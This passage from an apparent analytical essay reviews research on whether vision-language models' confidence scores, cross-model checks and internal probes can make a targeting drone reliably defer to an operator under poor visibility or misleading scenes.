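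Temperature scaling, a standard correction for stated confidence, made Qwen2-VL-2B more overconfident in severe darkness. Ferdous fitted the correction to clean images, where the model was right 99% of the time but stated about 90% confidence, so the correction raised its confidence. This was right for clean images, but in severe darkness it raised stated confidence from 0.87 to roughly 0.98 and calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756.

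The 22% figure needs some caution, because the same model got 60% right at the same darkness setting in Ferdous's follow-up. Each study used about 100 photographs, so chance can't explain a gap that large, and Ferdous doesn't discuss it. The scoring may have differed, because in the follow-up Ferdous accepted correct answers that ignored the requested format. The general pattern doesn't depend on this number, since newer models showed it in the fog study too, but how far accuracy falls in darkness is uncertain.

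### A threshold set in good conditions

A weapon's designers would probably set its confidence threshold before a mission and be unable to adjust it every time the weather changed. Ferdous's follow-up tested a fixed threshold on two versions of Qwen2-VL, with 2 billion (2B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. For each version, Ferdous chose the internal-confidence threshold that let the model answer 90% of the clean photographs, then kept that threshold for the damaged ones.

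| Model | Photographs | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong answers accepted per 100 photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | Clean | 90% | 2% | 2 |
| 2B | Severe darkness | 48% | 12% | 6 |
| 2B | Severe glare | 65% | 18% | 12 |
| 7B | Clean | 90% | 0% | 0 |
| 7B | Severe darkness | 39% | 0% | 0 |
| 7B | Severe glare | 44% | 0% | 0 |

The 7B model deferred all of the roughly 20 photographs it misread among the 100 darkest, as a deferring weapon should. It also deferred about 41 that it had read correctly. Averaged over all conditions, its internal confidence had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for the 2B model. The AUROC of stated confidence improved much less with size, from 0.61 to 0.69, and in darkness it remained close to chance even for the 7B model.

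This is the best evidence in these experiments that deferral can still work when visibility is lost, but it comes from a small and easy test. In severe darkness the 7B model answered on only 39 photographs. It made no errors on them, but by the calculation used earlier for conformal thresholds, its true error rate could still be as high as 5.7%. Supporting the drone's 0.1% limit would take about 2,300 accepted frames without an error. The other conditions add less evidence than they seem to, because they all use the same 100 photographs.

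The options were also usually easy to tell apart, because Ferdous picked the three wrong dishes at random. Telling a pipe from a rifle at dusk is harder because they look alike. Ferdous does not call the 7B model safe in severe darkness, where its AUROC dropped to 0.89, and recommends a separate check of image quality before the model is used.

### What compression does to confidence

Both models in the threshold test were compressed, as a model on a small drone would probably be. Ferdous used quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, in this case with 4 bits each, which allows only 16 levels. This lowered the 2B model's accuracy by just 1.6 percentage points, but the AUROC of its internal confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.80. The model also followed instructions less well, and gave a readable confidence number only 64% of the time, down from 99%.

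Compression can leave a model's accuracy unchanged because its answer depends only on which option has the highest probability, whereas its confidence depends on how high that probability is. Suppose the uncompressed model correctly identifies a pizza with a probability of 0.95 and mistakes a soup for a curry with a probability of 0.60. Rounding the parameters changes these probabilities to 0.80 and 0.85. Both answers stay the same, so accuracy does too, but the mistake now has the higher score, and any confidence threshold that accepts the correct answer also accepts the mistake.

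*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that compression can improve or worsen a model's calibration, depending on its training data. Models trained on carefully selected data tended to start out underconfident, and compression improved their calibration. Models trained on noisier web data started out overconfident, and compression made their calibration worse. These results concern calibration rather than ranking, so they don't contradict Ferdous.

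When a device has limited memory, Ferdous's results favour the larger compressed model, which beat even the uncompressed 2B model on accuracy (93.5% against 90.4%) and on AUROC (0.98 against 0.95). But larger models do not always produce useful confidence scores. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a newer 7B model from the same family, Qwen2.5-VL, on 2,000 general questions about images. The model was right 55.6% of the time, but its internal confidence was about 0.999 on every answer, so no threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. This may be partly an artefact of how the study computed confidence for very short answers, but a designer who used the same method would still get a useless score.

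### Harder questions than naming a dish

Results from broader tests are less encouraging than those from the food photographs. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models 849 multiple-choice questions and damaged the images in 19 ways at five strengths. The damage turned 23% of the originally right answers into wrong ones. For these answers, the models' uncertainty rose by an average of only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the published averages imply that mean confidence in the new wrong answers was at least 0.68. The researchers had picked questions that were sensitive to image damage, so the 23% overstates how often ordinary answers would change, but this selection doesn't explain why uncertainty rose so little when answers did change.

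*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with about 4 to 10 billion parameters on road scenes with added glare, fog, motion blur and obstructions on the lens. Its uncertainty score accounted for how much the image contributed to each answer. On questions from French driving theory tests, the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was between 0.49 and 0.57 for every model in every condition, including clean images. Since 0.5 is chance, error detection was already so poor on clean images that bad weather could hardly make it worse.

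On a second set of questions, about objects in street scenes, four of the five models started with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.67, and glare lowered it for all four. LLaVA-OneVision fell from 0.65 to 0.52, barely above chance. DriveFusionQA, a model tuned for driving, fell from 0.62 to 0.55 even though its accuracy rose slightly, from 35.3% to 36.4%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

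Mammen and colleagues also tried a method that emphasizes the parts of an image that seem relevant to the question. The method made Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving model, about 7 percentage points more accurate on the theory questions, but worsened both the ranking and the calibration of the model's confidence.

A 7B model could detect its errors on food, but models of similar size could not do so on roads. Part of the gap may come from the methods, since the studies used different models and different scores. The errors may also have had different causes. When the wrong options are chosen at random, a model rarely fails to name a dish unless the photograph is bad, and a bad photograph tends to spread the probability across the options. A model can get a driving theory question wrong even when every object is visible, because it misjudges who has priority or what a pedestrian will do. If so, internal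 confidence is much better at detecting failures to see than failures to interpret. The three men at dusk could cause either kind of failure, and a threshold tuned on object recognition would mostly protect against failures to see.

### Larger models

*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) tested three large commercial models, GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on images degraded by noise, blur and file compression. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy tended to widen as the damage increased. For example, GPT-4V correctly noticed a tag on a sheep's ear and stated 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence. The models sometimes refused to answer when the damage was severe. GPT-4V refused blurred images far more often than the others and was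 also the best calibrated. The test had only 78 questions, and all three models are long out of date.

Newer models from different developers differ widely in how often they are confidently wrong. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) examined photographs in which a model missed a small detail in the full image but found it in enlarged sections. Two Claude and two Gemini models each answered that they could not tell in about half of these cases. When the Claude models were wrong, they usually gave a confidence below 70, and confident wrong answers made up only 9% of the cases for Haiku and 5% for Sonnet, compared with 48% for Gemini Flash-Lite and 43% for Gemini Flash.

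Stated confidence can work, at least for Claude with this prompt, though it was nearly useless in Ferdous's small models. This matters to buyers who can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities. But the result may not carry over to other tasks. When the same Gemini models had to read printed codes that were too small, they claimed to have read them or gave high confidence at most 14% of the time. The researchers think multiple-choice questions encourage errors because they always offer a plausible guess.

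All of these studies damaged the images artificially or relied on details that were too small. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used camera, laser scanner and radar recordings from cars in real fog, rain, sleet and snow. One task was to judge whether a given sensor showed an object fully, partly or not at all. GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54%. For the camera alone, they scored 49% and 64%. Fog hardly changed the overall scores. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 38% in fog, and Gemini scored 56% and 57%. Both models were poor at judging what a sensor could show even in normal weather, so fog doesn't seem to be the cause.

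When asked what the car should do in poor visibility, GPT-5 chose the right fallback action 92% of the time and Gemini more than 99%. But GPT-5 located the danger correctly only 53% of the time, and Gemini 68%. Yan and colleagues conclude that models can choose cautious actions without identifying what is risky. The high scores for choosing an action may also overstate the models' ability, because the task was designed around conservative actions such as slowing down, and a model that always picked the most careful option would probably score well too. A drone that always did this would hold fire on the repair crew in fog, but it might also refer every tank it saw, even on a clear day.

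## Experiments with clear images that models misread

A confident misreading is a wrong interpretation of a scene to which the model assigns high confidence. Since a clear image gives no sign of the error, a weapon can defer only if the model's confidence falls for some other reason, such as the difficulty of the question. In most of the tests below, confidence fell too little. Asking a second model catches some errors that the first one repeats, but models from different companies also make some of the same errors.

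### Confidence lags behind difficulty

The clearest measurements come from models answering questions without images. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 language models answer six sets of questions and state their confidence. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 59% right, and most were underconfident on easy science trivia. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

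The researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age and had them guess the age at death. To vary difficulty without changing the subject, they asked the models for the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and compared these probabilities with American life tables. With a margin of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. From the easiest version to the hardest, the true probability fell by 82 points and confidence by only 46.

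Any confidence score that tracks accuracy only loosely will be too low on easy cases and too high on hard ones. A weapon that used such a score to decide when to request operator review would request it for easy cases, such as tanks in open fields, and act without it on hard ones, such as men digging beside a road.

Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Their overconfidence rose by only 0.17 points for each added point of difficulty, compared with 0.73 for the other six, although their guesses were hardly more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test makes difficulty obvious, because one year is clearly a narrower range than 20. By contrast, a sharp photograph of three men and a pipe looks easy to interpret whether or not the model has misread it.

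Newer models can be very well calibrated on text. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test (0.105). Five models did worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), a small recent model that a designer might choose for speed.

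### Hard questions about clear pictures

Dang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with images. One of their tests was MathVista, which consists of mathematical questions about legible charts, diagrams and other pictures. They tried six prompts for eliciting confidence from four small open models. Calibration error (ECE) stayed above 0.20 for all four models under every prompt.

One prompt told the model that it was "a cautious and humble expert" and that 100% confidence should be rare. Another told it to examine each option before rating it. MiniCPM-V-2.6 got about 41% of the MathVista questions right with either prompt. Its calibration error was 0.34 with the first prompt and 0.27 with the second. Its AUROC was 0.51 and 0.52, so its confidence scores were little better than chance at identifying its errors. Prompts sometimes helped on easier material. Step-by-step reasoning cut one Qwen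 model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.07 on a general test, but made MiniCPM's worse.

Larger commercial models did better on most of the tests, though not on the university-level MMMU-Pro. When Dang and colleagues kept only the answers in which GPT-4o stated the most confidence, about 81% were wrong, compared with about 67% of all its answers. Raising the confidence threshold would therefore have increased the error rate. The exact figures are doubtful, because the same paper elsewhere gives GPT-4o an overall error rate of 47% on this test. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the error rate stayed high for the other models they plotted, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whatever share of answers was kept.

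### Objects that resemble a known class

A model can also misread an object because it has never learned the right category and knows a similar one. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studies this problem in image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. If an aircraft missing from the list resembles a C-47 transport, the classifier will probably call it a C-47. In one test, a classifier trained on 50 aircraft variants was shown 50 others. A second test did the same with 100 bird species and 100 others. A third used 500 everyday categories from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 49,000 pictures of things outside those categories.

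A classifier can easily be confident when none of its labels fit, because its probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the only labels are "repair crew" and "bomb team", and the men by the road are archaeologists. If they look ten times as much like a bomb team as a repair crew, the classifier gives "bomb team" a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. That probability measures only how much better one label fits than the other, not whether either is correct.

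Chen and colleagues propose checking the classifier's top label by testing whether the picture is close to that class's training examples, whether it is clearly closer to them than to those of any other class, and whether its nearest neighbours mostly have the same label. Only the weakest of these results counts. The check also measures whether the picture resembles the training images in general. The table covers unknown items that the classifier labelled with at least 90% confidence.

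| | Birds | Aircraft | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident unknowns accepted, ordinary threshold | 44% | 87% | 76% |
| Known items refused, ordinary threshold | 24% | 48% | 26% |
| Confident unknowns accepted, new check | 20% | 7% | 34% |
| Known items refused, new check | 41% | 70% | 24% |
| Confident unknowns accepted, ordinary score refusing as many known items as the new check | 26% | 33% | 85% |

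The new check rejected 375 of the 388 unknown aircraft and 189 of the 281 unknown birds that the ordinary classifier had confidently accepted. But it also rejected 70% of the aircraft it was supposed to recognize. The fair comparison, in the last row, shows that most of the improvement on birds came from being stricter, while on aircraft and ImageNet the check itself contributed a lot.

When the researchers replaced an older image encoder with a stronger one, the classifier accepted and correctly labelled 50% of known aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of confident unknowns, up from 48%.

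Unlike these classifiers, a VLM isn't limited to a fixed list of classes and can write "archaeologists". A targeting program that accepts only "military" or "civilian" restores that limit. The remedy applies to VLMs less well than the problem does, because the check needs labelled examples of every class, and nobody has them for every sentence a VLM might write. Chen and colleagues also concede that the check can't separate an unknown class from a known one if the encoder represents them identically.

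### Familiar pictures with one thing changed

Optical illusions can test whether a model reads the picture or recalls the usual answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. Researchers can redraw the figure so that the two circles differ in size, and a model that knows the famous figure may still call them equal. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used six classic illusions this way and found that models missed the changes and gave the expected answer. Many of the models in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) also kept their answer when the image no longer supported it.

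In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), models were nearly perfect on the original illusions and well below chance on the altered ones. Guessing would have produced scores around chance, so the models were applying a rule that the altered pictures break. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is a genuine one. The drone in the earlier example, trained mostly on clips of bomb-laying, would run the same risk.

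*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) tested two recent models that did better, answering correctly when the drawing contained a real 10% difference. But on many unaltered figures they still reported the illusion that people see, even after the prompt told them the truth. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) likewise found that warnings in the prompt did not remove the bias, although accurate information existed inside the model. If that holds beyond illusions, a line in the prompt such as "do not assume that men digging are hostile" would do little to prevent that mistake.

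### What a briefing does to the picture

A weapon's model would rarely receive a picture without other information, which might include a mission briefing, a map label or an intelligence report. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how one accompanying sentence changes a model's answers about a picture. They took 499 computer-generated pictures of scenes that defy common sense and wrote a question about each whose common-sense answer was wrong. Then they added a sentence, generated by a Gemini model, that was either true or supported the wrong answer. In the last column, the model first described the picture without the sentence, and a second call received the description and the sentence together.

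| Model | No sentence | True sentence | False sentence | False sentence, picture described first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 26% | 18% | 8% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 56% | 44% | 67% | 86% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 36% | 22% | 42% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 29% | 52% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36% | 38% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 56% | 60% | 78% | 68% |

GPT-5.1 adopted a false claim in 92% of cases, despite an instruction in the prompt to prioritize the image. On ordinary photographs, a false sentence cut its accuracy from 64% to 39%.

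The other five models were more accurate with a false sentence than with a true one or none. Part of the advantage over no sentence may come from the instruction to trust the image, which the prompt without a sentence lacked. A false claim may also direct a model to the detail in the image that contradicts it. These results don't support a simple rule that models accept the text in their prompts.

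The wording of the false sentence also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.1 got 48% right when the researchers softened the sentence, and 68% on a subset of 100 pictures for which GPT-4o had written the false sentences instead. The wording that lowered accuracy most was specific and assertive, as military briefings tend to be.

Suppose a briefing reads "A bomb team is active on this road". The model can reasonably use this, since the commander may have good information that the camera lacks. But the model may report a bomb team because of the briefing, and the operator may then take the report as independent confirmation. An out-of-date map label, like the one on the Iranian school, would create the same problem. Withholding the briefing until the model has described the frame would help the operator tell what came from the image and what came from the briefing.

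The two-step method can, however, discard a correct sentence, because its second call is told to prefer the description over the sentence when the two conflict and the first call's confidence was above 0.7. If the model confidently misread the pipe as a bomb, this rule would discard a correct message that the water company is digging there today. Lai and Huang scored accuracy but not calibration, so their results don't show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors that false text caused.

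### Behaviour and intention

Understanding the three men by the road requires inferring their intention. Few tests appear to measure a VLM's confidence as well as its accuracy on such scenes. Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, a study of robots that work beside people. They gave models only the beginning of an action and assessed both calibration and selective prediction, because a robot that acts on an overconfident early guess could hurt the person beside it. They describe their evaluation as the first systematic one of its kind, which suggests that little such work existed before March 2026. A robot predicting someone's next movement also has a simpler task than a drone inferring why men are digging.

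Most research on abstention tests missing evidence rather than mistaken interpretation, possibly because missing evidence is easier to test. A researcher who blacks out 70% of a picture knows that the answer is gone, and can make many such items quickly. Testing mistaken interpretation requires collecting clear scenes that mislead models and establishing what the people in them were doing. The driving theory questions described earlier are a partial substitute, since they ask about priority and likely behaviour as well as objects. The models' confidence was almost useless for detecting errors on the undamaged images in that test, and it would be unwise to assume that it works better for judgements of hostile intent.

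### Asking the same model again

A defender of deferral can reply that the system could query the model ten times, or query several models, and defer whenever the answers disagree, rather than rely on a single score.

Disagreement among repeated answers is a good sign of a doubtful input. Wang and colleagues found that semantic entropy, which measures this disagreement, separated poor images from clean ones among the photographs by blind people in their benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.81 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of this success may be superficial. For Gemma 4 12B, answer length alone did better than semantic entropy (0.87 against 0.77), and 71% of its answers to poor images were refusals.

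Flagging the errors themselves is harder. Wang and colleagues also used computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, for which they had a complete record of the objects. They altered the pictures or questions and looked for answers that changed from right to wrong. Across all the scoring methods they tried, the change in a model's uncertainty score identified these errors with a median AUROC of only 0.60. The score after the alteration did somewhat better, at 0.69.

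*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) explains that semantic entropy detects uncertainty, which is different from error. On questions about common misconceptions, which language models confidently repeat, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58. Althoubi reports that semantic entropy scored 0.46 on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues defined, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and 0.88 on other errors. Althoubi also cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed.

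Taking a majority vote among a model's answers can make things worse, because voting amplifies whichever answer the model favours. If a model reads the roadside correctly in 40% of its attempts and reports a bomb in the other 60%, the majority of 11 attempts has only a 25% chance of being right. The split between the answers would still be a useful warning if the system reported it along with the winning answer. But if the model reports a bomb 99% of the time, all 11 answers will usually agree, leaving no split to report.

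### Asking a different model

A second model is more useful, and the best evidence comes from current models. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), models had to give the point in an image where a user should click. The table shows how often a second attempt landed on nearly the same wrong point as the first.

| First model | Second attempt by the same model | Second attempt by a different model |
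| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 | 83% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 73% | 48% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 64% | 29% |

These shares are like m, the rate of missed deferrals in the school bus example. If a drone misread ten buses and deferred only when two readings disagreed, at GPT-6.1's rates it would strike about eight of them when the model checked itself and about four when another model checked it. This is only an illustration, because clicking is a very different task and GPT-6.1 made just 23 errors. The other model caught 14 of them, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 80%.

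When shown an enlarged view, the second model caught 68 to 78% of the remaining errors. The system then acted on 85 to 88% of the items and was wrong on 2.6 to 3.6% of those. That error rate is good for office software but at least 26 times the 0.1% limit derived for the drone from Chow's rule. Having a model review its own draft helped much less. In a related task, a model reviewing its own list of the items on a screen confirmed true and false entries at nearly the same rate.

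When models make errors independently, their agreement is evidence that they have read the scene correctly. If two such models each misread one scene in ten, both will misread only one in a hundred, and they will seldom give the same wrong answer. But models trained on the same web pages and news footage can learn the same wrong associations, in which case their agreement partly reflects their shared training data.

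*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a text question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, where chance would produce 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but a second model may be less likely to catch those that remain.

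Adding more models has the same limit. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) combined 17 VLMs from eight families on three sets of questions about images and found that they were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. By the usual formula for equally correlated voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), a correlation ρ of 0.29 reduces 17 voters to the equivalent of three. On 1.5 to 6.5% of the questions, the majority was wrong although the best single model was right. To keep several versions of one model from outvoting the rest, Bugaud had each family vote internally first, which raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points.

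In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a text-only test, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. That last figure is more encouraging for deferral than the vote's accuracy, because a system that deferred whenever any model disagreed would have caught nearly all the majority's errors. However, it would also have deferred every question that only a single weak model got wrong.

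Even a rule that strict would miss errors that every model shares. The six images described earlier, which fooled all three VLMs Zhang compared, belong to a set of 11 from three benchmarks. The set is small and Zhang's criteria were narrow, but the three models were unanimous on those images, so a system that polled all of them would have found no disagreement.

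## Whether doubt exists inside the model and can be trained into its answers

Even when several models agree on a wrong answer, one of them might still contain a sign that the answer may be wrong, because an answer reflects only part of the computation behind it. In Zhang's experiments, for example, blurring part of an image changed the encoder's output but rarely the answer. Researchers have found internal signals of missing evidence that seldom affect models' answers, and have trained models to use these signals. The signals are strong on questions like those used to find them, but much weaker on other kinds.

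### How a probe works

Each layer of a VLM converts every token into a new list of numbers, usually thousands, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations to see whether they carry a given piece of information, such as whether the question can be answered from the image. Training the probe does not change the model.

Engineers could build one for the drone from several hundred frames, each with a question that the frame either can or can't answer. They would run the model on each frame and record the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins. Then they would average the activations for the answerable questions, do the same for the unanswerable ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, d. A new frame with activations h gets this score:

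score = (h − c) · d

Here c is the midpoint between the two averages, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. A positive score means the activations look more like those for an answerable question. If the scores also separate answerable from unanswerable questions on frames the engineers set aside, the activations carry information related to answerability.

However, the model may not use that information when it answers. The probe may also have found some other difference between the two groups. If the engineers took most of the unanswerable frames at night, a probe that detected only darkness would do well, so the choice of test questions matters as much as the classifier.

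### Removing the giveaway cues

In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, Jialuo He and Huangxun Chen checked three earlier benchmarks for cues of this kind. They trained classifiers on the activations of a model given only the question (with any answer options) or only the image. Whether a picture can answer a question depends on both, so neither classifier should do much better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from the question alone | Accuracy from the image alone |
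| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-UPD | 90% | 54% |
| TUBench | 69% | 61% |
| UNK-VQA | 54% | 53% |
| VAD-R (new) | 48% | 48% |

MM-UPD had the worst result. In the part where its designers had removed the right option, a classifier that saw only the text could tell whether a question was answerable 99.8% of the time. UNK-VQA did well, since a text-only classifier was right about 54% of the time, about the same as calling every question unanswerable.

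He and Chen then built VAD-R, whose unanswerable questions concern ordinary, unedited photographs:

1. A large Qwen model wrote questions about the photographs, some answerable and some not, with reasons. An initial quality check left 30,386.
2. A classifier that received only the text tried to predict which questions were answerable. The researchers kept the 8,357 that it found hardest.
3. Another Qwen model compared the 4,066 unanswerable questions in this group with their photographs. It confirmed 926 of them with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1.
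4. The researchers added 926 answerable questions, then divided the 1,852 into 1,226 for training, 326 for development and 300 for the final test.

Almost half of the questions are about the number of objects, and the rest are about object positions, written text and symbols, or attributes such as colour. A person who checked 100 test questions found 93 correctly annotated.

The selection shares a weakness with Madhusudhan and colleagues' benchmark because it keeps only gaps in the evidence that a VLM recognized with high confidence when asked to look for them. He and Chen ran their probes on older Qwen models, which may recognize the same gaps easily. VAD-R therefore provides little evidence about gaps that models miss even when asked.

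### A signal that rarely reaches the answer

He and Chen tested eight open and three closed models in two ways. They either asked a question about an image directly or asked whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, with only "yes" or "no" allowed as a response.

| Models | Prompt | Unanswerable questions caught | Answerable questions accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Answer the question | 11.4% | 100.0% |
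| Open | Judge whether it can be answered | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Closed | Answer the question | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Closed | Judge whether it can be answered | 94.9% | 68.4% |

Part of the improvement comes from a general shift towards "no", since the closed models also rejected nearly a third of the answerable questions. But half of the questions are answerable, so this shift alone would have left overall accuracy near 50%. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 81.7%, so the models must have had usable information about which questions lacked evidence.

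The probes suggest that this information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the researchers found the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions when the model was judging them. When they applied it to activations recorded while the model was simply answering, the AUROC was 0.90 on the development questions, almost as high as the 0.92 for the judging prompt. A 7B model from the same family reached 0.94 in the same test.

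Yet when the 3B model responded to the test questions, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining only 56.67% of the time. So even if a probe can decode a signal, the model may not use it. He and Chen suspect that training rewards answers so heavily that the signal has little effect on the output, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

### Making the model decide first

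The researchers first tried to strengthen the model's internal signal by training its activations to match those from the judging prompt. Doing so raised accuracy by only 0.66 percentage points over ordinary training, because it affected the choice of output words only indirectly.

Their main method, Rep2Act, makes the choice part of the output. Before anything else, the model writes A for answerable or U for unanswerable. Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier on activations from the layers where the signal is clearest. In the second, they train this classifier together with a small set of added parameters, using four objectives:

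- The model should reproduce a reference explanation and response.
- The classifier should sort the questions correctly.
- The correct letter should beat the other letter by a set margin.
- The reference explanation should be more probable after the correct letter than after the wrong one.

The margin objective uses this penalty:

penalty = max(0, γ − s × (v_A − v_U))

Here v_A and v_U are the model's raw scores for the two letters, γ is the required lead, and s is +1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. Suppose the required lead is 2 and the question can't be answered from the frame. If U leads A by only 0.5, the model has chosen the right letter but the penalty is still 1.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards clear decisions. The last objective is meant to stop the model from writing U and then answering anyway.

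In use, the software averages two estimates of the probability that the question is answerable, one from the classifier and one from the scores for A and U. It inserts A if the average is at least 0.5 and U otherwise. The model then writes the rest of its response after that letter.

The 3B model's accuracy in choosing whether to answer rose from 56.67% to 86.33%, and the 7B model's rose from 59.33% to 88.67%. The first two objectives alone raised the 3B model's accuracy to 73.00%, which accounts for more than half of its gain. Adding the margin raised it to 78.33%, but the response then contradicted the letter 11% of the time, compared with less than 1% with all four objectives. Performance on three ordinary image benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

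Rep2Act also trains the model to explain what evidence is missing. An earlier method, LVLM-LP, inserted a fixed refusal phrase whenever a probe classified a question as unanswerable, and left the unchanged 3B model to generate the reason. With LVLM-LP, the model chose correctly between answering and refusing 81.33% of the time, but it gave a correct answer or a valid reason 26.00% of the time, compared with 30.00% without LVLM-LP.

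### The same model on other benchmarks

The gains mostly disappeared on benchmarks that other researchers had built differently. The table gives results for the 3B model. AUROC measures how well each method separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and the last two columns show how often the model correctly answered or abstained.

| Benchmark | AUROC, Rep2Act | AUROC, LVLM-LP probe | Right choice before training | Right choice after training |
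| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAD-R | 0.93 | 0.91 | 56.7% | 86.3% |
| TUBench | 0.57 | 0.57 | 53.3% | 56.8% |
| UNK-VQA | 0.58 | 0.56 | 50.6% | 55.4% |

An AUROC of 0.57 or 0.58 is too close to chance to support He and Chen's claim that Rep2Act "generalizes effectively to out-of-distribution data". They point out that Rep2Act did better than the other methods they tried on the 3B model. It also had a higher average F1 score on TUBench than GPT-4o, 53.3% against about 52.2%. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a system catches with the share of its abstentions that are right. But a program that always abstained would score about 65%, because TUBench has nearly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

 

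The difficulty of the other benchmarks for a 3B model may partly explain the drop. TUBench includes computer code, geometry and tables, and if the model can't read a diagram, its activations may carry no information about what the diagram lacks. That explanation wouldn't help a drone's operator, though. The simple LVLM-LP probe also lost its advantage, so the problem isn't specific to Rep2Act. An engineer who tested either method only on held-out VAD-R questions would have measured an AUROC above 0.9 and had no reason to expect a result near chance on a new kind of scene.

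### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar questions and a likely reason for it. They trained ten small language models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on text-only multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Accuracy meant the probability that the model gave to the right option. Test questions came from categories left out of training.

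Before training, the models' stated confidence correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, their predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73. Some of this gain may come from a change in method, because the researchers read the trained predictions from a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

They then checked whether the predictions really tracked accuracy or something related to it, which they call output consistency:

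consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 1 if one option has all the probability and 0 if every option has the same share. It doesn't depend on which option is right.

Suppose a model chooses among four interpretations of the roadside scene and gives "burying a bomb" a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88, but if the men are laying a pipe, its accuracy is 0.01. A model that gave "laying a pipe" 0.97 and each of the others 0.01 would have the same consistency but an accuracy of 0.97. A confidence score that tracked consistency would be equally high for both models.

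On medical topics left out of training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). They were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. But when models trained on arithmetic were given science or medical questions, their predictions tracked consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, predictions tended to track accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to the training data.

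Confident errors can escape detection because a model's activations can register how strongly it favours an answer on any topic, but whether the answer is true depends on the world. If the training text contains a false claim, the model may favour it as strongly as a true one. Yax and colleagues conclude that highly consistent errors may be undetectable from inside the model.

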